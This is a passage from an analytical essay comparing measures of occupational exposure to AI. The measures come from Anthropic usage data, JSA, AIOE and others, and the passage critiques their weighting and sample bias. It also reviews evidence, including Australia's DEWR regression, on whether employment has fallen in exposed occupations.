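2. They counted a feasible task as covered only if it appeared often enough in work-related Claude use in August and November 2025.
3. They gave full weight to automated use and half weight to augmentative use.
4. They averaged the results over each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

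Suppose a job is 40% data entry, which people hand over to Claude entirely, 40% report writing, which they do with Claude, and 20% lifting boxes. Its observed exposure would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

Computer and mathematical occupations scored 33%, compared with a β of 94%. Computer programmers scored highest of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, were in occupations that scored zero. A zero means none of the job's tasks reached the minimum in Claude's data, so some of these workers may well use AI.

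Massenkoff and McCrory concluded from the gap between 33% and 94% that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But some of the gap comes from their weighting, which counts collaborative use at half. If people used Claude for every task in a job but always collaboratively, the job would score only 50%. A score of 33% could mean that Claude is taking over tasks that fill a third of the working week, or that it is helping with tasks that fill two-thirds of it. The half weight is reasonable in a measure of displacement risk, but it makes the score a poor measure of how widely people use AI. Other gaps reflect a real lack of use. Authorising drug refills, for instance, has a β of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks slow adoption in such cases.

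In the official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034, growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. β alone showed no such relationship, so the usage data seem to add something. But the projections are also forecasts, and the government analysts who published them in 2025 could already see which jobs people were using AI for, which may explain part of the agreement.

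Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear difference in how unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release between the most exposed quarter of US workers and the 30% with no exposure. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller one. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. This drop was barely statistically significant, and some of those who did not start such jobs may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to study.

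### Who is in the data?

An obvious objection is that Anthropic is studying its own product. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo interviewed Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who complained that there is "no independent source to corroborate" such company reports. Anthropic publishes its aggregate data, so outsiders can redo the calculations, but they cannot check whether Claude classified the conversations correctly. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups put their own questions to samples of about 250,000 conversations each, and it kept no right to block inconvenient findings. These researchers did not see the conversations either. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch.

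The results depend on how the question is worded. One of the groups, at Stanford, found that the person set the direction and Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of conversations from April and May 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 51.4% for collaborative use at about the same time, because the Stanford group asked a different question. For example, someone who writes "translate this document" has set the direction but has also handed over the task.

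Claude's users are also not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that scores from platform data combine two things: what AI can do in an occupation, and how far the platform reaches the people in it. They measure the second with the ratio

ψ = an occupation's share of conversations ÷ its share of employment.

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of US employment, so their ψ is about 9. For food preparation workers the shares are 0.7% and 8.8%, and ψ is about 0.08.

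To see whether this affects research findings, Yin and Ogut used US census survey data from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. They repeated the estimate with exposure scores from different platforms and dates, keeping the rest of the method the same. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, employment was 0.12 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure, and with the latest it was 0.22 points lower. With data from Claude's business interface, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. They then reweighted their version of observed exposure to match the workforce, which removed 93% of the estimated effect, and the remainder was not distinguishable from zero. The reweighting also reduced the link with the official job projections by 45%.

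These results are good evidence that an employment estimate from a single platform's data is fragile, but they do not show that 93% of the effect was an artefact. Programmers are over-represented on Claude partly because Claude is good at programming, so dividing by ψ removes some real exposure along with the bias. The reweighted ranking puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top. Yin and Ogut note that these are large occupations, but the number of cashiers in a country does not affect how much of a cashier's work AI can do. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range.

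Their version of observed exposure also seems to differ from the original. They describe it as weighting β by each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered once it passes a minimum, so another million conversations about debugging would not raise programmers' coverage. This should make the original less sensitive to who uses Claude, but some sensitivity remains because the tasks of people who rarely use it may never reach the minimum. Massenkoff and McCrory report that occupations rank in almost the same order under many alternative choices, such as a different minimum or weight for augmentation. Those checks vary how Claude's data is processed, so they do not test whether the results depend on whose conversations are in it. A separate project, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), had seven AI models rate tasks and then calibrated the ratings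 to one platform's users. The calibration shifted exposure towards higher-wage occupations, the bias one would expect from Yin and Ogut's argument.

Counts of conversations also don't measure hours of work, because a one-line question and the building of an entire app each count once. Observed exposure accounts for how long workers spend on each task, but not for how many of them use Claude for it or how much of the task Claude does. In a survey of US workers, Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, even where others doing very similar work did. They also found that chat data put too many conversations into generic activities. Yin and Ogut cite an example from that paper: more than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data count as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 1.6% of workers. The most common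 5% of tasks account for 57% of use in chat data but only 19% in the survey.

Google's Gemini data also suggest that AI use is broad but uneven within jobs. TechInformed reports that Google matched nearly 15 million April 2026 interactions to O*NET tasks and found Gemini activity in occupations that make up 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21% of tasks had enough use to pass Google's minimum.

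## Do the studies agree on augmentation, and has Australian employment followed the scores?

The studies agree better on automation than on augmentation, which each of them defines differently:

| Study | What counts as augmentation | Can one job rate high for both automation and augmentation? |
|---|---|---|
| JSA | A direct rating of how far AI could improve the way people do a task | Yes, the two scores are separate |
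| ILO (2023) | A low average automation score with a wide spread across tasks | No, each occupation goes into one category |
| OpenAI–Pennsylvania | No separate measure | One score covers both |
| IMF | High exposure in a job whose setting and training favour keeping the worker | No, an exposed job is above or below a cut-off |
| Anthropic | A conversation in which someone learns from Claude, works through a task with it or asks for feedback | A conversation cannot, but a job can involve many of both kinds |

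JSA found more potential for augmentation than for automation, and Anthropic found slightly more augmentation than automation in chats from November 2025. Anthropic's result does not confirm JSA's, because the two studies define augmentation differently. JSA compared two ratings of what AI could do, while Anthropic counted the ways people used AI to get help.

### Which jobs rank as exposed

Clerical work is highly exposed under almost every definition. It has the highest automation scores at JSA and makes up most of the ILO's top gradient. Data entry keyers are near the top of Anthropic's observed exposure, and clerical workers lead the IMF's ranking once it accounts for complementarity. Manual work mostly ranks low. These results are not fully independent, since OpenAI's models helped produce all of them except the IMF's. The finding about clerks is still plausible, because language models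 can fill in forms.

The agreement does not extend to professional jobs. In JSA's comparison, judicial and legal professionals score 34 out of 100 on JSA's automation measure and 92 on AIOE. Both scores could be right, since AIOE rates the abilities a job requires and JSA rates its tasks.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) converted AIOE and observed exposure to Australian occupations for *AI and employment in Australia* (2026). These are the five most exposed occupations on each measure:

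| Measure | Occupations in order, starting with the most exposed |
|---|---|
| JSA automation | Keyboard operators; telemarketers; filing and registry clerks; human resource clerks; call centre workers |
| AIOE | Actuaries and statisticians; purchasing and logistics clerks; accountants; auditors and company secretaries; psychologists |
| Observed exposure | Call centre workers; keyboard operators; sales representatives; software programmers; ICT support technicians |

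JSA's list and the observed exposure list share two occupations, and AIOE's list has none in common with either. The measures also differ on manual jobs. Observed exposure is zero for almost all of them, whereas JSA's automation scores vary and put delivery drivers above the average for all occupations. GPT-4's score for that job may reflect other technology, since a language model cannot drive a van.

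### DEWR's employment test

If JSA's automation scores indicate where AI replaces labour, employment should have grown more slowly in high-scoring occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. DEWR tested this in July 2026 by sorting occupations by automation score into five groups, each with the same number of occupations. By February 2026, employment had grown by 5.6% in the most exposed group and 9.5% in the least exposed. Growth in the most exposed group weakened only after the start of 2024, and its employment in February 2026 was slightly lower than two years earlier.

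AI is only one possible reason for the gap. The least exposed fifth includes aged and disabled carers, child carers and electricians, and demand for them can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Many jobs in the most exposed fifth were already in relative decline. That group's share of employment fell from 28.7% in February 2015 to 27.0% in February 2026, at a similar pace before and after ChatGPT's release. But the number of software and applications programmers, who are in the most exposed fifth, grew by 25% to 199,000. Of the six occupations with the highest scores, only call centre workers were below their November 2022 level.

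To allow for earlier trends, DEWR fitted a statistical model to quarterly employment in 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026. The model includes a typical size for each occupation and a common rise or fall for each quarter. After accounting for these, DEWR estimated how employment growth varied with the exposure score, separately for the 32 quarters up to November 2022 (β_pre) and the 13 quarters after it (β_post). The main result is the change between the two periods:

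Δβ = β_post − β_pre = −0.00138 − 0.00004 ≈ −0.0014.

DEWR measured exposure in standard deviations from the average occupation. For an occupation one standard deviation above average, growth was therefore about 0.14% a quarter slower than the earlier pattern implied. Over 13 quarters, using the unrounded estimate of −0.00142, this adds up to

13 × (−0.00142) ≈ −0.018, and exp(−0.018) ≈ 0.98,

or employment about 2% lower. An occupation that would have had 10,000 workers has roughly 180 fewer, though it may still have grown.

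The estimate is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but its 95% confidence interval is wide. The same calculation at each end of the interval gives employment 0.3% to 3.3% lower. The common quarterly term absorbs any effect that is equal across all occupations, so the estimate would not reflect firms becoming a little more cautious about hiring for every kind of job because of AI.

DEWR also estimated the relationship quarter by quarter. Only one of the 31 quarters it tested before November 2022 differed significantly from that month. Six of the 13 later quarters were significantly negative, and the negative pattern is clearer in recent data. This is consistent with firms adopting AI gradually, but also with any other slow shift away from clerical work after the pandemic.

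### The result depends on the exposure measure

DEWR then replaced JSA's scores with the two alternatives and kept the rest of the model unchanged:

| Exposure measure | Occupations | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSA automation score | 355 | Negative, about 2% by February 2026 | 0.018 |
| AIOE | 267 | Negative but smaller | 0.25 |
| Observed exposure | 264 | Close to zero | 0.95 |

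DEWR calls this the strongest reason for caution about its findings. It still prefers JSA's scores because they use Australian occupations, focus on automation and are not limited to one AI product. The use of Australian occupations is a good reason. The focus on automation is a good reason to prefer JSA's scores to AIOE, which was not designed to separate automation from other kinds of exposure and so could give a weak result even if AI were replacing workers. It is a weaker reason to prefer them to observed exposure, which gives automated use full weight and has a similar top five to JSA's. Observed exposure does cover only Claude, but JSA's scores depend on a single model's ratings.

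Imperfect matching of occupations could also explain part of the difference. The US and Australian classifications do not correspond one to one, so DEWR averaged the US scores where several US occupations matched one Australian occupation, and left out about a quarter of the 355 occupations because they had no match. The omitted occupations have about the same average JSA score as the rest, but their employment could have changed differently.

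DEWR did not report results for JSA's scores on the 267 and 264 matched occupations alone, so its comparison changes both the measure and the sample. By a rough calculation, losing a quarter of the occupations would widen the margin of error by about 15%, which would make JSA's result barely significant (p of about 0.04) even if the estimate did not change. The smaller sample could therefore explain some loss of significance, but it does not readily explain why the estimate with observed exposure is almost exactly zero.

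That zero has other possible explanations. More than half of the occupation codes have an observed exposure score of zero, the minimum, so the measure misses differences among them that JSA's scores capture. JSA's scores may also happen to line up with something else that slowed clerical employment. DEWR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The quarterly estimates using AIOE show the opposite. After a break in early 2020, employment shifted towards more exposed occupations, and the estimates for the latest quarters are positive, small but significant. AIOE gives high scores to professional jobs, so the pandemic is a more likely cause of the break than ChatGPT, which was released more than two years later.

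Other changes to the model had mixed effects. The estimate stayed negative but lost significance when DEWR left out the pandemic years (p = 0.14) or used hours worked instead of employment (p = 0.068). For job advertisements, it was positive but not significant. DEWR found no relationship using ordinary least squares regression (p = 0.996), but considers that method poorly suited to occupations of such different sizes. The estimate grew, however, when DEWR gave larger occupations more weight or assumed that any effect began a year after ChatGPT's release. It also held up when DEWR controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to the business cycle.

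DEWR planned quarterly updates but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The February figures were the last that the Australian Bureau of Statistics published under ANZSCO, and DEWR said it could not update the analysis until late 2026, when data under a new classification would become available.

A more recent staff note from the Reserve Bank of Australia, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), used JSA's automation scores and similarly found little evidence of material disruption so far, with tentative signs of weakness in more exposed occupations, particularly for younger workers. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has also started asking employers directly how AI has affected their vacancies. In *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), about 82% of businesses reported no effect, 4% a reduction and under 1% an increase.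 These answers do not depend on exposure scores, though employers may not know how AI has affected their hiring.

### Does the distinction between automation and augmentation predict outcomes?

DEWR's test cannot resolve this because it used only JSA's automation scores. Major notes that occupations with high automation scores tend to have high augmentation scores too, so DEWR's 2% cannot be attributed to automation or augmentation alone.

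The best-known evidence that the distinction matters comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. After controlling for shocks to individual firms, it found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The changes were mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. The paper took that distinction from Anthropic's classification of conversations, so the finding supports the last definition in the opening table but provides little evidence about JSA's augmentation score.

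In an August 2026 revision with data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) estimated that employment of young workers in more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline among young workers. DEWR cites Lambert and Schindler (2026), who argue that remote work can explain it. People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home, and firms with remote staff may prefer experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results hold when they exclude occupations suited to remote work, so the dispute is partly about how well such a test can separate the effects of AI exposure and remote work, which tend to occur in the same jobs. DEWR also cites studies of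 the United States and Denmark that found no significant fall in employment in more exposed occupations. Those results are mostly for workers of all ages and are compatible with a decline confined to people in their first jobs.

In Australia, employment of people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than that of people aged 25 and over since ChatGPT's release, partly because the young population has grown. The share of young graduates in degree-level jobs rose from 51.1% to 52.2%. These figures do not contradict the US finding, because they combine exposed and unexposed occupations. The labour force survey is too small for DEWR to split detailed occupations by age. According to DEWR, an Australian study that uses administrative records (Gross, 2026) found that hiring and earnings were no worse overall in more exposed occupations, with some signs of lower hiring among younger workers.

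Australian job advertisements give some support for the distinction. Gupta (2026), in *The AI jobs debate has a twist*, reports an analysis by SEEK, an online job marketplace, of white-collar job advertisements. Early-career openings grew where AI mostly helps people do their work and shrank where it mostly does the work itself, and so far the growth has been stronger than the decline. For example, the share of advertisements for electronics engineers aimed at early-career workers rose by 3.0 percentage points in 2025. However, advertisements show what employers say they want, and one vacancy may lead to several hires or none.

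Canadian employment data give less support to the IMF's version of the distinction. A Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), grouped jobs by exposure and complementarity and found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of group.

### How much does the age of the scores matter?

JSA's scores come from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. DEWR argues that this matters for its test only if newer models have changed the ranking of occupations. If AI had improved equally at every job, DEWR's standardised scores and its results would stay the same.

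The argument is slightly too strong, because the model uses the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose three occupations score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and better AI raises the middle score to 0.7. The ranking stays the same, but the middle occupation now scores close to the most exposed one, so the estimate could change.

*Who Counts as Exposed?*, a 2026 project by three MIT researchers, partly tests whether the ranking has held. The researchers updated the halved-time test from "GPTs are GPTs" and told their AI raters to imagine an agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software using the worker's own access. They then compared the version of their index calibrated to Claude use with GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

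Across occupations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. This supports DEWR. But the correlation fell to 0.54 when the researchers counted only tasks that AI could speed up directly, without further software. One would expect agents to make the most difference here, since they can operate programs that a 2023 chatbot could not. The usual half weight for tasks that need added software hides much of this change. JSA's automation prompt did not specify whether to count such software, so it is hard to know which correlation is the better guide to JSA's scores.

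Some of the reshuffling is due to method. The researchers changed the models, the instructions and the imagined AI system together, so the fall to 0.54 doesn't reflect progress in AI alone. Court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21, though speech recognition has not got worse since 2023. The new instructions exclude tasks that depend mainly on someone being there in person, which probably explains much of the drop. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, but the calibration to Claude's users may account for some of that.

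Even so, the MIT index does not fit JSA's expectation that agents would mostly affect routine tasks that already scored high. Office and administrative support fell well below its 2023 level in the index, while legal work and business and financial operations rose.

JSA's GPT-4-based scores still fairly reflect the AI that many firms were using for much of the period up to February 2026, but they will fit later employment data less well. Solicitors, for example, are in the middle fifth of occupations on these scores. If AI agents reduced the hiring of solicitors, DEWR's estimate would barely change, because occupations near the average have almost no influence on it.
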